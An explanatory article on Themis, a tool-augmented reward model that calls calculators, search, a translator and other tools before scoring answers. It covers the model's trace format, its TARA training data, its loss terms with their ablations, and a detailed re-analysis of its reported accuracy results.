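# Themis: a reward model that calls calculators, search engines and code before it scores an answer

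## How Themis scores an answer, and why it calls tools

Themis is a reward model, a language model adapted to grade answers. Given a question and an answer, it outputs a number meant to predict how much people would prefer that answer. Most reward models compute this number directly from their weights, the numerical values set during training. Before scoring an answer, Themis can call an outside tool, such as a calculator or a search engine, read the result, and write out some reasoning about it.

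*Tool-Augmented Reward Modeling* (Li, Chai and colleagues, 2024) sets out the method behind Themis and its results. Lei Li, Yekun Chai and five co-authors, from Zhejiang University and the Chinese technology company Baidu, first posted the paper in October 2023. The machine-learning conference ICLR accepted it on 16 January 2024 as a spotlight, a distinction given to a small share of accepted papers. On 9 February 2024 the team released the code, data and model weights in the project's repository, ernie-research's *Tool Augmented Reward Model* (2024). The released model has about seven billion parameters and builds on Vicuna, an open chat model from 2023. It is separate from the code reward models in *Themis* (Paul, Gurevych and Glavaš, 2026), which score programs on several criteria. It is also separate from the reward models in *ToolRM* (2025) and in another paper called *ToolRM* (Li, Tu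 and colleagues, 2026), which grade the tool calls that other models make.

### What a reward model is for

A language model first learns to continue text. This makes it fluent, but a false or rude continuation can be as probable as a true or helpful one. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) pushes the model towards answers that people prefer.

Training usually starts with fine-tuning a language model on examples of good answers. People then compare two answers to the same question and pick the better one, which produces a preference pair. Developers train a reward model on many thousands of these pairs. In the last stage, the language model being trained, called the policy, writes answers to new questions. The reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm, often proximal policy optimization (PPO), adjusts the policy's weights to make high-scoring answers more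 likely. PPO limits how much the policy can change in one step.

Reinforcement learning needs far more graded answers than any team of labellers could supply, so a reward model that predicts the labellers' preferences scores the answers instead. The policy learns from those scores. If the reward model gives a correct sum and an incorrect one the same score, training doesn't teach the policy to get sums right, and if it scores the incorrect one higher, training makes the policy worse at them.

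Training the reward model itself takes a way of measuring how badly it ranks a pair. The standard measure is the pairwise loss:

loss = −log σ(r_w − r_l)

Here r_w is the score of the better answer (w for "winner") and r_l is the score of the worse one. The logarithm is natural. The sigmoid function, σ(d) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)), maps any number d to a value between 0 and 1. The formula is based on a model of paired comparisons that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. In that model, σ(r_w − r_l) is the probability that a person shown both answers would choose the better one. A low loss means that the reward model assigned a high probability to the choice people made.

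In one of Li and colleagues' examples, the question is whether a person could use gravity to achieve perpetual motion, since gravity is always present. The better answer explains that an object does work only while it falls, losing potential energy as it gains kinetic energy. The worse one recommends tying a string to a spinning top and letting gravity pull it forever. Themis searched Google, found a passage explaining that the fall must eventually stop, and scored the better answer 1.48 and the worse one −0.71.

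The difference is 1.48 − (−0.71) = 2.19, and σ(2.19) is about 0.90. Under the Bradley–Terry model, this means there is about a 90% chance that a person would prefer the sensible answer. The loss is −log 0.90, or about 0.11. If Themis had given the two answers equal scores, σ would have been 0.5 and the loss about 0.69. If the scores had been swapped, the loss would have been about 2.30.

The size of the correction varies in the same way. The slope of the loss with respect to the difference is σ(d) − 1, about −0.10 for the pair as scored and −0.90 for the pair with its scores swapped. Training therefore makes larger corrections for pairs that the model ranks wrongly or barely separates.

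The pairwise loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding 5 to both would not change it. This means the loss gives zero no special meaning, and a score of 3 is good or bad only compared with the score of another answer to the same question.

### What the weights cannot supply

The pairwise loss trains a reward model on which answer people preferred, but gives it no way to check the reasons for that preference. A plain reward model scores an answer to a question in a single pass through the network, using only its weights, with no tools or written reasoning. Li and colleagues list three weaknesses of relying on weights alone: no access to real-time information, poor arithmetic, and difficulty with languages that are scarce in the training text.

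To notice one false step in a six-step calculation, a plain reward model has to redo the steps internally, with nowhere to write down intermediate results. Code is difficult for a similar reason. Two programs can differ by a single character, with one correct and the other broken, and the dependable way to tell them apart is to run them, which a network that only reads text and outputs a number cannot do. Yesterday's weather is a harder limit, because the model's weights were set before yesterday and don't contain the fact, however large the model is or however much it was trained.

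A plain reward model outputs a score in all these cases anyway. When it has no way to determine the fact, it has to base the score on other features that tend to accompany better answers in the training pairs, perhaps a confident tone or a tidy layout. Such cues can work well on average and still fail on a particular answer.

Li and colleagues based Themis's use of tools on the way people solve problems. A human labeller looks up an unfamiliar claim and uses a calculator to check a long sum. If labellers consulted a search engine before choosing between two answers, their choices rest on evidence that isn't in the preference pair, and an ordinary reward model has to learn to reproduce those choices without it. Giving the model the same tools lets it find some of that evidence.

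Themis has seven of them.

| Tool | What Themis sends | What comes back |
|---|---|---|
| Calculator | Equations from the answer | Whether they hold, and which one fails |
| Code interpreter | A program to run against test cases | The result of the run |
| Translator | Text in another language | A translation, from Baidu's translation service |
| Google Search | A search query | Text from the web |
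| Calendar | One date or two, or a date and a number of days | A weekday, the gap between two dates, or a later date |
| Weather | A city and a date | Conditions such as temperature, humidity or wind speed |
| WikiSearch | A search phrase | Text from Wikipedia |

These tools leave Themis with very different amounts of work. The calculator and the code interpreter return results that nearly settle whether the answer is correct. The calendar returns a fact that Themis only has to compare with the answer. A search engine returns text, which may be irrelevant or may answer only part of the question.

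Another of Li and colleagues' examples also calls for judgement. The question is why people still vouch for supply-side economics, and the answer explains the theory and its supposed benefits for consumers. The plain reward models gave the answer low scores. Themis ran a Google search and gave it a high one, which the researchers count as a success. A search can confirm that the answer describes the theory accurately, but the model still has to rely on its weights to judge whether the answer explains well why people believe the theory.

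### Five stages from question to score

Themis works through five stages: Thought, Action, Observation, Rationale and Reward. The first four are text and together make up the trace, while the fifth is the answer's numerical score.

The format builds on two earlier methods. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues showed that large language models solve more problems when prompted to write out intermediate steps before the final answer, a technique known as chain-of-thought prompting. ReAct, by Shunyu Yao and colleagues, then interleaved such reasoning with actions. The model writes a thought, issues a command to an outside system, reads the result and continues. ReAct uses this loop to complete a task or answer a question, while Themis uses it to score someone else's answer.

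Li and colleagues made data to train and test the model, and ernie-research released that data. A small example from it shows each stage. The question is what day of the week 3 May 2004 was, and the answer to be scored is Friday.

In the **Thought** step, Themis writes a sentence on whether it needs a tool and what for. Here it writes that it needs to look up which day of the week the date falls on.

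**Action.** Themis then writes the tool call in a fixed format that software can parse. The call consists of the tool's name, here the calendar's weekday function, followed by its input, 2004-05-03.

**Observation.** A program outside the language model writes this part. It reads the Action, calls the tool and pastes the result into the text, in this case the single word "Monday". Some questions need more than one call. To check a claim about the weather in a city a given number of days after some date, Themis has to get the later date from the calendar and then pass it to the weather service.

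**Rationale.** Themis compares the answer with what the tool returned. Here it writes that the answer, Friday, contradicts the calendar, which returned Monday, so the answer is wrong. For the other answer, Monday, the call and the Observation are the same and only the Rationale differs.

**Reward.** A feed-forward layer, a small block of arithmetic at the end of the network, turns the model's internal state into one number. That state reflects the whole sequence, from the question to the last word of the Rationale, because each position in this kind of language model draws on everything before it.

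A plain reward model computes r(x, y), where x is the question, y the answer and r the score. Themis computes r(x, y, c), where c (for context) is the trace of Thought, Action, Observation and Rationale written for that question and answer. Each answer in a preference pair has its own trace, so the pairwise loss has the same form as before but compares r(x, y_w, c_w) for the preferred answer with r(x, y_l, c_l) for the rejected one. Training also adds loss terms that teach the model to write the trace.

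A plain reward model gives no explanation for a strange score. With Themis, a human reader can use the trace to see which tool it called, with what input, and whether the reasoning followed from the result. But the feed-forward layer computes the score from the network's internal state rather than reading it off the Rationale's conclusion, so the architecture allows a high score after a strongly negative Rationale. Training has to make the two agree, and only tests can show how far it has done so.

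Scoring is also slower. A plain reward model makes one pass, while Themis has to generate text piece by piece and wait partway through for an outside service to respond. Li and colleagues list this delay as a limitation and note that it depends on the network connection and the tool's speed.

### Grapes and strawberries

The fullest example of the method is a school word problem. Karlee has 100 grapes and three fifths as many strawberries. She gives each of two visiting friends, Giana and Ansley, a fifth of her grapes and a fifth of her strawberries. How many pieces of fruit does she have left?

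The answer that Themis has to score proceeds in six equations.

| Step | Equation in the answer | Correct? |
|---|---|---|
| Strawberries at the start | 3/5 × 100 = 60 | Yes |
| Grapes for each friend | 1/5 × 100 = 20 | Yes |
| Strawberries for each friend | 1/5 × 60 = 12 | Yes |
| Grapes left | 100 − (2 × 20) = 60 | Yes |
| Strawberries left | 60 − (2 × 12) = 34 | No, the result is 36 |
| Total | 60 + 34 = 94 | Yes as a sum, but it carries the 34 forward |

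The right total is 60 + 36 = 96. The method is sound and five of the six equations are correct. The error is small and falls in the middle of a fluent solution, so a reader judging by general appearance would likely miss it.

Themis opens with a Thought that it needs the calculator to verify the working and the final answer. The Action sends all six equations to the calculator. The Observation is that the calculations are incorrect, since 60 − (2 × 12) does not equal 34. The Rationale is that the working contains an error, so the final answer is wrong.

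The Rationale is less exact than the tool's output. It describes the calculations for Karlee's remaining grapes and strawberries as both incorrect, but the grape count of 60 is right, and the calculator's result did not contradict it. The mistake doesn't change the overall verdict, but it shows that the Rationale, as a language model's paraphrase of the evidence, can misstate a precise result.

Li and colleagues compare Themis on this problem with two plain reward models, one built on BERT, an older and much smaller language model, and the other on Vicuna. They judge Themis's score more reasonable than those of the plain models, one of which gave the faulty answer a score of 3.21. The pairwise loss fixes only the differences between scores, so the example would be more informative if it also included the scores for a correct solution. It does show that the tool can find the error and that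 the finding reaches the Rationale.

Themis copied all six equations from the answer, which comes from a data set whose solutions mark their arithmetic explicitly. The calculator tests whether the two sides of each equation are equal. It has no access to the story about Karlee and her friends, so it can't check whether the equations fit the problem.

Suppose a different answer left out Ansley and subtracted only the fruit given to Giana. It would calculate 100 − 20 = 80 grapes, 60 − 12 = 48 strawberries, and a total of 80 + 48 = 128 fruits. These equations are all true, so the calculator would report no error, although the answer is wrong by 32. To catch the mistake, Themis would have to note in its Rationale that the question mentions two friends, or set up the problem itself and send its own equations to the calculator. The five-stage format permits either, but both depend on the language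 model interpreting the problem correctly.

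## Building the training data and training the model

A general chat model such as Vicuna has to be trained to write a Thought, a tool call and a Rationale in Themis's format. Li and colleagues therefore built a training set, the Tool-Augmented Reward dAtaset (TARA). It contains about 15,000 preference pairs, and each answer in a pair comes with a complete trace.

### Four steps to a trace

Li and colleagues first collected questions and answers. They used public data sets for the calculator, the code interpreter, the translator and the two search tools, and wrote rules to generate questions for the calendar and the weather service. A weather question, for example, comes from a template with gaps for a city, a date and one of seven properties, such as humidity or wind speed. The researchers filled the gaps from lists and used ChatGPT to vary the wording. They took the correct answer from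 the weather service and changed it slightly to make the wrong one.

They then connected the seven tools. They also added an eighth category of question, which needs the calendar and the weather service in turn.

In the third step, three instances of the language model GPT-4, each with its own prompt, wrote most of the text. The first wrote wrong answers, because most of the public data sets contain only correct ones. It received a question with its correct answer and had to write a false one that looked just like it. The second, the tool caller, read a question with one of its answers and wrote the Thought and the Action. A person then ran the tool and recorded the result as the Observation. The third read all of this and wrote the Rationale.

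Last, the researchers filtered out traces with an invalid format, more than three steps, no relevant tool call, or results that caused parsing errors. They also edited GPT-4's wrong answers to match the correct ones in punctuation, spacing and sentence structure. Without that edit, a reward model could have learned that answers missing a full stop tend to be false, and scored well without checking the answers.

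These filters mostly test the form of a trace, so a Rationale that misreads its Observation can pass all of them if the format is valid and the call is relevant.

Li and colleagues acknowledge several limits of this process. Each trace GPT-4 wrote cost money, and two traces for each of 15,000 pairs makes about 30,000. Writing the rules by hand also took work, and each tool that needs its own rules adds more. Every question in TARA is a single turn, so the data contain no conversations in which an answer depends on earlier turns.

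### A record from the calendar subset

The question about 3 May 2004 is a training record that ernie-research published as a sample of the data. Its main fields are these, with the Rationales paraphrased:

| Field | Better answer | Worse answer |
|---|---|---|
| Answer | 2004-05-03 is Monday | 2004-05-03 is Friday |
| Label | 1.0 | −1.0 |
| Thought | Look up the weekday of the date | The same |
| Action | Calendar.week_day | The same |
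| Action input | 2004-05-03 | The same |
| Observation | Monday | Monday |
| Rationale | The answer agrees with the calendar | The answer contradicts the calendar |
| GPT-4's score | 1.0 | −1.0 |

The labels 1.0 and −1.0 mark which answer is better. The pairwise loss uses only that ranking, so Themis doesn't learn to output those numbers.

Each answer also has a score from the GPT-4 instance that wrote the Rationale, and here the score matches the label. Checking for mismatches would be an easy way to flag Rationales that may have wrong conclusions, but the filters that Li and colleagues describe don't include this check.

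### Eight subsets and two kinds of label

| Subset | Questions and better answers | Worse answers | Training pairs | Test pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiSearch | Natural Questions, real queries typed into Google | GPT-4 | 5,399 | 284 |
| Google Search | WebGPT comparisons, long answers to open questions | The answer people liked less | 3,932 | 134 |
| Translator | MLQA, questions in seven languages | GPT-4 | 1,682 | 300 |
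| Calculator | GSM8K, school word problems | GPT-4 | 877 | 154 |
| Code | HumanEval and MBPP, short programming tasks | Programs from a code model that fail the tests | 486 | 189 |
| Weather | Templates | Altered correct answers | 476 | 158 |
| Multi-Tools | Templates | Altered correct answers | 432 | 144 |
| Calendar | Templates | Altered correct answers | 320 | 166 as listed, probably 106 |
| Total | | | 13,604 | 1,469 |

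The Calendar test count of 166 pairs looks like a misprint for 106. With 166, the column adds up to 1,529, which is 60 more than the total Li and colleagues state, and using 106 removes the gap. A count of 106 also fits most of their Calendar results. Accuracies of 63.21%, 83.02% and 83.96% correspond to 67, 88 and 89 pairs out of 106, but no whole number of pairs out of 166 gives any of them. One accuracy, 80.91%, fits neither count. Themis's overall accuracy of 93.31%, an average over all test pairs, also comes out right with 106 but not with 166.

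The subsets make up quite different shares of the training and test sets. The two search subsets account for 69% of training pairs but 28% of test pairs. The three template subsets account for 9% of training pairs and, with the corrected Calendar count, 28% of test pairs. An average over the test set therefore gives template questions about three times the weight they had in training.

In seven of the eight subsets, the better answer is the correct one, and nobody chose it by comparing the two. For example, a word problem has a known solution, a program passes or fails its tests, and the weather service reported a specific temperature. The eighth subset, Google Search, takes its pairs from WebGPT, an OpenAI project on answering questions using a web browser, for which people compared two long answers to the same question. These pairs record human preference, which can depend on clarity or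 completeness as well as truth.

The Google Search subset has 4,066 of the 15,073 pairs, or 27%. TARA thus mainly trains a model to rank true answers above false ones, which is a narrower task than predicting what people prefer. The task is even narrower on the template questions, because Themis checks answers with the same tool that supplied the correct one. If it makes the right call and reads the result correctly, it has enough information to rank the pair.

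### The training loss

Themis has to learn two things at once, to write traces and to score answers. The training loss has a part for each:

L_total = L_RM + α ( Σ (L_tool + β L_Observation) + ω L_Rationale )

L_RM is the pairwise loss on the two scores. The terms inside the outer brackets train the model to reproduce the traces in TARA. L_tool covers the Thought and the Action, L_Observation covers the text the tool returned, and L_Rationale covers the reasoning at the end. The sum Σ runs over the tool calls in a trace, so a calendar question contributes one L_tool and one L_Observation, and a two-tool question two of each.

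The text terms use the standard language-model training loss. The model reads the trace up to some point and assigns a probability p to the token (a word or piece of a word) that comes next. The loss for that token is −log p, which shrinks towards zero as p approaches 1.

The researchers choose the values of the other three symbols. β is 1 if the model is trained on Observations and 0 if it isn't, and ω works the same way for Rationales. The multiplier α applies to all of the trace text, and Li and colleagues set it to 1 for Themis.

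Setting α to 0 removes the bracketed terms and leaves L_total = L_RM, the loss of a plain reward model. Li and colleagues trained their plain reward models this way, also leaving the trace out of the input so that the score r(x, y, c) becomes r(x, y). Themis is therefore an extension of the plain design.

When an answer needs no tool, the sum over tool calls is empty. Li and colleagues write that they mixed such examples into the training data to teach the model when to do without a tool, although each of TARA's eight subsets is built around one or two tools. The formula leaves out two parts of the training. The model also learns to imitate the better examples by predicting their full text, and the researchers blanked 1% of Observations at random to prepare it for tools that fail.

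### The settings

Li and colleagues started from the seven-billion-parameter version of Vicuna and trained it for five epochs, or passes through the data. They used a learning rate of 0.00001, batches of 64, and eight Nvidia A100 processors with 40 gigabytes of memory each. If each item in a batch is one preference pair, the model's weights were updated about 213 times per epoch and a little over 1,000 times in total. The question and answer could use up to 512 tokens, and the generated trace up to another 1,024.

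The plain reward model built on Vicuna used the same settings as Themis, so learning rate and batch size can't explain any gap between the two. The model built on BERT trained for eight epochs, with a learning rate ten times higher and a batch size of 128.

The plain Vicuna model reached its best accuracy after one epoch. Themis needed more epochs because it was learning to call tools as well as to score, though it was already more accurate than the plain model after the first. The researchers kept the best-performing version of each model from training. TARA has no separate validation set, so if they chose these versions by test accuracy, the reported figures for all the models are probably a little high.

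### Training on text that a tool writes

The least obvious choice in the loss is β = 1, which trains Themis to predict what its tools will return. When Themis is in use, it reads the word "Monday" from the calendar's output, but during training the loss also penalises it for failing to predict that word. A model that gave the seven weekdays equal probability would have a loss of −log(1/7), or about 1.95, on that word. It could lower the loss by learning to work out weekdays or by memorising that this date was a Monday.

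Li and colleagues trained versions of Themis, each with one loss term removed, to find out what each kind of text contributes. In the mixed-tool setting, they trained a single model on all eight subsets.

| Version | β | ω | Accuracy on all test pairs | Accuracy on Multi-Tools pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Themis | 1 | 1 | 93.31% | 99.31% |
| No Observation loss | 0 | 1 | 90.90% | 73.51% |
| No Rationale loss | 1 | 0 | 89.31% | 68.72% |

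Without the Observation loss, Themis ranks about 35 fewer test pairs correctly. The Multi-Tools subset loses about 37, so results on the other subsets combined barely change and may improve slightly. Removing the Rationale loss has a wider effect, with about a quarter of the drop coming from outside Multi-Tools.

Themis has to write a Rationale for every answer it scores, and switching off L_Rationale removes its training for this. Switching off L_Observation only removes training in predicting tool replies, which the tools supply anyway during scoring, so the drop on two-tool questions is more surprising. Predicting these replies may teach the model how calls and replies are related. That would matter most when the model has to use the date returned by the calendar in its next call, to the weather service.

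The Vicuna reward model without tools ranked 81.25% of the Multi-Tools pairs correctly. Both reduced versions of Themis did worse, so their traces seem to have made the scoring worse. Li and colleagues don't report how many of the second tool calls went wrong in these versions, and that count would help test this explanation.

Later builders of tool-using judges have mostly left tool output out of the loss, a practice known as masking. In *Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Xu, Chen and colleagues mask it in TIR-Judge, a judge that runs code, because the model might overfit by memorising the outputs. They mask it during reinforcement learning and during the supervised training that one version receives first. ReVeR, the judge in Liu and Wang's *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026), learns by imitating a stronger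 model's traces, much as Themis does, but it is also not trained to predict the program outputs it reads.

These choices don't refute the result for Themis. Xu and colleagues give a reason for masking, but their main experiments don't include a judge trained without it. Both later judges also use only a code interpreter, while Themis has to interpret web pages, translations and weather reports. The ablation by Li and colleagues still compares versions of a judge directly, though it covers one model family and gives a single figure for each version.

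Researchers have tested masking more often on models that do tasks than on models that grade answers. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning for language models, gives the usual rule that the loss should cover only tokens the model produced. Experiments in *Search-R1* (2025) support this rule. A seven-billion-parameter model trained by reinforcement learning to answer questions with a search engine averaged 0.431 across seven question sets with the retrieved text masked and 0.343 without masking. A similar comparison in *ZeroSearch* (2025), on a smaller model, gave 36.07 with masking and 34.53 without. *ReToolSQL* (2026), which trains a model to query databases, says one reason for masking is to stop the model from memorising the rows that come back.

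The drop in *Search-R1* is weak evidence about β because the loss in those experiments works differently from the one in Themis. Reinforcement learning makes every unmasked token more likely when the model's final answer is right and less likely when it is wrong, even if the token comes from a retrieved web page. In Themis, L_Observation always makes the tool's actual output more likely.

A closer match is the supervised experiment by Zhang, Makhija and colleagues (2026) in *Don't Mask the Environment*. They trained models to carry out tasks in a computer terminal, either on the commands alone or on the commands and the terminal's output with equal weight, which corresponds to β = 1. After this supervised stage, the two versions did about equally well. The four-billion-parameter models solved 4.5% of tasks on the first attempt when trained on commands alone and 4.4% when trained on output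 too. After both went through the same reinforcement learning, the figures were 5.6% and 7.2%. With eight billion parameters, the version trained on output solved fewer tasks on the first attempt (11.0% against 12.3%) but more when each model had sixteen tries (27.0% against 23.6%). Themis never goes through that later stage, so these results suggest that β should matter little. It did matter little for the mixed-tool model outside the Multi-Tools subset, but the separate models trained on each of the two search subsets ranked fewer pairs correctly without the Observation loss.

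The weight on tool output can matter a lot. In *ECHO*, Shrivastava, Kauffmann and colleagues (2026) added a prediction loss on terminal output to reinforcement learning, as a separate term that doesn't depend on whether the attempt succeeded. This roughly doubled the share of tasks that two of their three models solved on a public benchmark, from 2.70% to 5.17% and from 5.17% to 10.79%. Weights between 0.01 and 0.05 were useful. At 0.1 performance stalled or declined, and at 0.2 some models began issuing commands that were no longer useful but had easily predicted output. Li and colleagues tried only weights of 0 and 1. Their training is supervised, so the best weight for it may be quite different.

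Some tool output may not be worth training the model to predict. A weekday follows from the date, but the exact wording of a web page is largely unpredictable. The ordinary loss, −log p, still pushes hard on tokens that the model has little hope of guessing, so *Policy and World Modeling Co-Training for Language Agents* (2026) replaces it with 1 − p. If the model gives a token probability p = 0.01, the ordinary loss pushes the raw score for that token with a strength of 1 − p, or 0.99. The replacement pushes with a strength of p(1 − p), or about 0.01.

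Themis offers mixed evidence for that reasoning, which implies that search results should be the least useful Observations to train on. When Li and colleagues trained a separate model for each subset, dropping the Observation loss lowered accuracy on Google Search from 76.12% to 64.48%, and on WikiSearch from 95.07% to 90.49%. In the mixed-tool model, dropping it lowered accuracy on Google Search only from 64.92% to 62.69%, a difference of three pairs, and raised accuracy on WikiSearch from 93.31% to 94.37%.

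## Testing whether the tools improve the rankings

Li and colleagues tested Themis on TARA's 1,469 test pairs, mainly comparing it with a plain reward model built on the same seven-billion-parameter Vicuna. They measured ranking accuracy, the share of pairs in which the better answer gets the higher score. Guessing would give about 50%. The table covers the mixed-tool setting and the single-tool setting, which uses a separate model for each subset.

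| Subset | Plain, mixed | Themis, mixed | Plain, single | Themis, single |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translator | 33.67% | 90.91% | 34.33% | 88.40% |
| Weather | 83.54% | 100.00% | 86.08% | 100.00% |
| Multi-Tools | 81.25% | 99.31% | 79.17% | 99.31% |
| Code | 88.36% | 99.47% | 85.19% | 99.47% |
| Calendar | 83.96% | 100.00% | 80.91% | 100.00% |
| Calculator | 94.16% | 98.05% | 98.05% | 98.70% |
| WikiSearch | 92.61% | 93.31% | 93.31% | 95.07% |
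| Google Search | 72.39% | 64.92% | 65.13% | 76.12% |
| All pairs | 75.63% | 93.31% | 75.04% | 94.23% |

Themis gained 17.7 points in the mixed setting and 19.2 in the single-tool setting. The smaller plain model, built on BERT, reached 69.10% and 65.01%.

### Where the 17.7 points come from

Li and colleagues don't break the gain down by subset, so the figures below are not from their paper. They come from multiplying each subset's mixed-tool accuracy by its number of test pairs, using 106 for Calendar.

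| Subset | Extra pairs Themis ranks correctly | Points of the overall gain |
|---|---|---|
| Translator | about 172 | 11.7 |
| Weather | 26 | 1.8 |
| Multi-Tools | 26 | 1.8 |
| Code | 21 | 1.4 |
| Calendar | 17 | 1.2 |
| Calculator | 6 | 0.4 |
| WikiSearch | 2 | 0.1 |
| Google Search | −10 | −0.7 |
| All pairs | about 260 | 17.7 |

The Translator tool accounts for about two thirds of the gain. On the other 1,169 pairs, Themis is right 93.9% of the time and the plain model 86.4%, a gap of about 7.5 points.

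The plain model's score on Translator is hard to explain. Guessing should get about half the pairs right, but the plain model got only a third right, even after training on pairs of the same kind, and the BERT model got 22.67%. With 300 test pairs, chance can't explain scores that low. Both models must have learned some cue that favors the wrong answer in the test set, perhaps because the training and test pairs differ in some way or because some labels are reversed. Li and colleagues don't discuss this. If the plain model had scored at chance on Translator, the overall gain would have been about 14.3 points. Themis's own score of 90.91% is also odd, though less so, because it doesn't match a whole number of pairs out of 300. It does match 270 out of 297, so a few pairs may have been dropped.

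The three template subsets (Weather, Calendar and Multi-Tools) add another 4.7 points. Themis is nearly perfect on them, as expected, because its own tools supplied the correct answers. The plain model's 84% on Weather is more surprising, because the questions concern days such as 19 June 2023 and the model cannot look up the weather. Even BERT, released years before those dates, reached 80.38%.

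Two explanations seem likely, though there is no direct evidence for either. Some of the altered values in the wrong answers may look implausible for the city and season. And because the questions reuse the same cities and dates, a model could see a city's weather for a given day in training and again in the test. Either way, the plain model's score on these subsets is weak evidence of how it would do on a new city and date.

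That leaves Code, Calculator, WikiSearch and Google Search, with 761 pairs in total. Themis ranks 90.8% of these correctly and the plain model 88.3%, a gap of 2.5 points, or 19 pairs. Themis gains more than 19 pairs on Code alone, so it does worse than the plain model on the other three tools combined.

The tools add little on Calculator because the plain model is already very good at it. With one model per tool, Themis ranks 152 of the 154 pairs correctly, and the plain model ranks 151. The plain model's high score is surprising because poor arithmetic was one of the reasons for adding tools. GPT-4 wrote the wrong solutions, and they may differ from the right ones in ways a model can learn to spot without checking the arithmetic.

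In mixed training, Themis loses only on the Google Search subset, by ten pairs out of 134. Li and colleagues attribute the decline to the questions' varied sources, especially Reddit, which overlap with other subsets. But a difference of ten pairs in a set this small could be chance, and Themis wins on this subset by 11 points when each tool has its own model. These pairs also record human preference, so a search can do less to determine which answer should rank higher.

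### Larger models and cheaper training

Li and colleagues also trained Themis on larger versions of Vicuna and with low-rank adaptation (LoRA). LoRA takes much less memory because it leaves the original weights fixed and trains only small added matrices. They trained all of these models on the full mix of tools.

| Version of Themis | All pairs | Translator | Google Search | Multi-Tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
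| 7B, fully trained | 93.31% | 90.91% | 64.92% | 99.31% |
| 33B, fully trained | 95.21% | 93.54% | 73.72% | 99.31% |
| 7B, LoRA | 82.57% | 73.33% | 46.26% | 58.33% |
| 13B, LoRA | 85.26% | 72.00% | 57.85% | 75.69% |
| 33B, LoRA | 90.74% | 84.66% | 58.95% | 99.30% |

Larger models are more accurate under both kinds of training. The method of training matters more than size, since the 33B model with LoRA still falls short of the fully trained 7B model. With LoRA, the 7B model does worse than guessing on Google Search and only a little better on two-tool questions. Without Translator, it ranks 84.9% of pairs correctly, below the 86.4% of the fully trained plain model. Learning to write traces seems to take more adjustment than LoRA's small matrices allowed, at least in the one configuration that Li and colleagues report.

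The fully trained 33B model gains 1.9 points overall, and on Google Search it does about as well as the plain 7B model. Li and colleagues don't report results for a plain 33B model. A larger plain model might know more facts and read more languages, so we can't tell from these results whether the advantage of tools grows or shrinks with size.

### Tests on other data

TARA's test pairs come from the same sources as its training pairs. A harder test is to have Themis rank answers on data not designed around its tools.

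The first such test used HH-RLHF, a collection of human comparisons of chatbot answers for helpfulness and harmlessness, made by the AI company Anthropic. Li and colleagues sampled 150 pairs, but most of the percentages they report are possible with 120 pairs and not with 150. For example, 52.50% of 120 pairs is 63, but 52.50% of 150 is 78.75, which is not a whole number.

With no training on HH-RLHF, Themis scored 55.00% and the plain Vicuna model 35.78%. Most of this gap exists because the plain model again scored below chance. Themis's score on the 120 test pairs is too close to 50% to rule out guessing. After fine-tuning on 500 pairs, Themis scored 70.00% and the plain model 65.83%, a difference of five of the 120 test pairs.

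A larger experiment gives better evidence. The researchers added 50,000 HH-RLHF pairs and 13,700 WebGPT pairs to the TARA training data. Themis ranked 77.59% of HH-RLHF test pairs correctly, compared with 72.34% for the plain model. On WebGPT test pairs, Themis scored 69.53% and the plain model 66.68%. RAFT, a reward model of similar size from another team, did better on HH-RLHF, with 79.52%, but it had trained on about twice as many pairs from that collection.

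Themis loses on the 134 pairs of the Google Search subset in the main test, but it is ahead by 2.9 points on the larger WebGPT test, which has about 2,400 pairs from the same source. The loss therefore probably doesn't mean that searching makes Themis worse at this kind of question. However, Li and colleagues don't report how often Themis called a tool on WebGPT or HH-RLHF. In many HH-RLHF pairs, the better answer depends on tone or on whether to refuse a request, which can't be settled by searching, so the gain there may come more from the written reasoning than from the tools.

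TruthfulQA is closer to the tasks the tools are meant for. Its 817 multiple-choice questions target common misconceptions. Themis scores each choice, and the highest-scoring one counts as its answer. For a question about what the physics laboratory CERN did in 2012, Themis searched Google and gave 6.96 to the answer that CERN discovered the Higgs boson. The other choices, that it ended the world, created a black hole or triggered a doomsday scenario, all scored below −21.

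Themis chose correctly on 36.8% of the questions and the plain model on 30.7%, a difference of about 50 questions. Li and colleagues also tested both models on Chinese trick questions translated into English, which is where the perpetual-motion example comes from. Themis ranked 73.3% of the answer pairs correctly and the plain model 68.0%.

The paper's abstract gives more prominence to a comparison with Gopher, a language model that DeepMind introduced in 2021. Gopher has 280 billion parameters, forty times as many as Themis, and scored 29.5% on TruthfulQA. The comparison is uneven because Gopher was trained only to continue text, while Themis was trained on thousands of pairs of answers, mostly one true and one false. Themis could also search the web during the test.

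Size isn't much of an advantage on TruthfulQA either. Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans, who built it, found that the largest models they tried were generally the least truthful, because they were better at imitating what people write. The plain Vicuna model, with no tools, beat Gopher by 1.2 points. Themis's tools and written reasoning might therefore explain only the other 6.1 points of its lead.

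TruthfulQA has since become easy for strong models, at least in a simpler form. For *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025) took 400 of its questions and paired the best answer to each with a randomly chosen wrong one. Judges without tools were already so accurate on these pairs that the researchers used them mainly to check that adding tools didn't make the judges less accurate. Guessing gives 50% on such pairs, so these results aren't directly comparable with Themis's 36.8%.

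Findeis and colleagues also ran Themis on their own pairs of long factual answers and maths solutions, and on pairs from RewardBench, a standard test of reward models. It scored between 48.0% and 49.5% on every set, no better than guessing. The result surprised them, and they caution that mistakes in their setup may have caused it. Themis's code tool also needs test cases for each problem, which TARA includes but ordinary preference data doesn't, so a user with ordinary pairs would face the same obstacle. The low scores are also consistent with Themis having learned patterns specific to TARA.

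### Tools or written reasoning?

Themis calls tools and writes out its reasoning, while the plain model does neither, so comparing them can't show how much of the difference comes from the tools. Training Vicuna on the same pairs to write a Rationale without calling any tool would separate the two effects, but the experiments by Li and colleagues don't include such a model. The versions of Themis with a loss term removed don't separate them either, because they still call tools.

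The experiment isn't needed to show that weather questions require a tool, since reasoning can't supply the missing fact. It is much less clear that translation requires one. Most of the gain comes from Translator, and a model that wrote its own rough translation before scoring might have closed much of the gap.

Findeis and colleagues offer some evidence on this, though with much stronger models and no training. In their system, a language model selects the tools that suit an answer, then uses their results to reach a verdict. The tools are a web-based fact checker and two uses of a code interpreter, one for programs and one for maths. If no tool seems useful, the system uses an ordinary judge instead.

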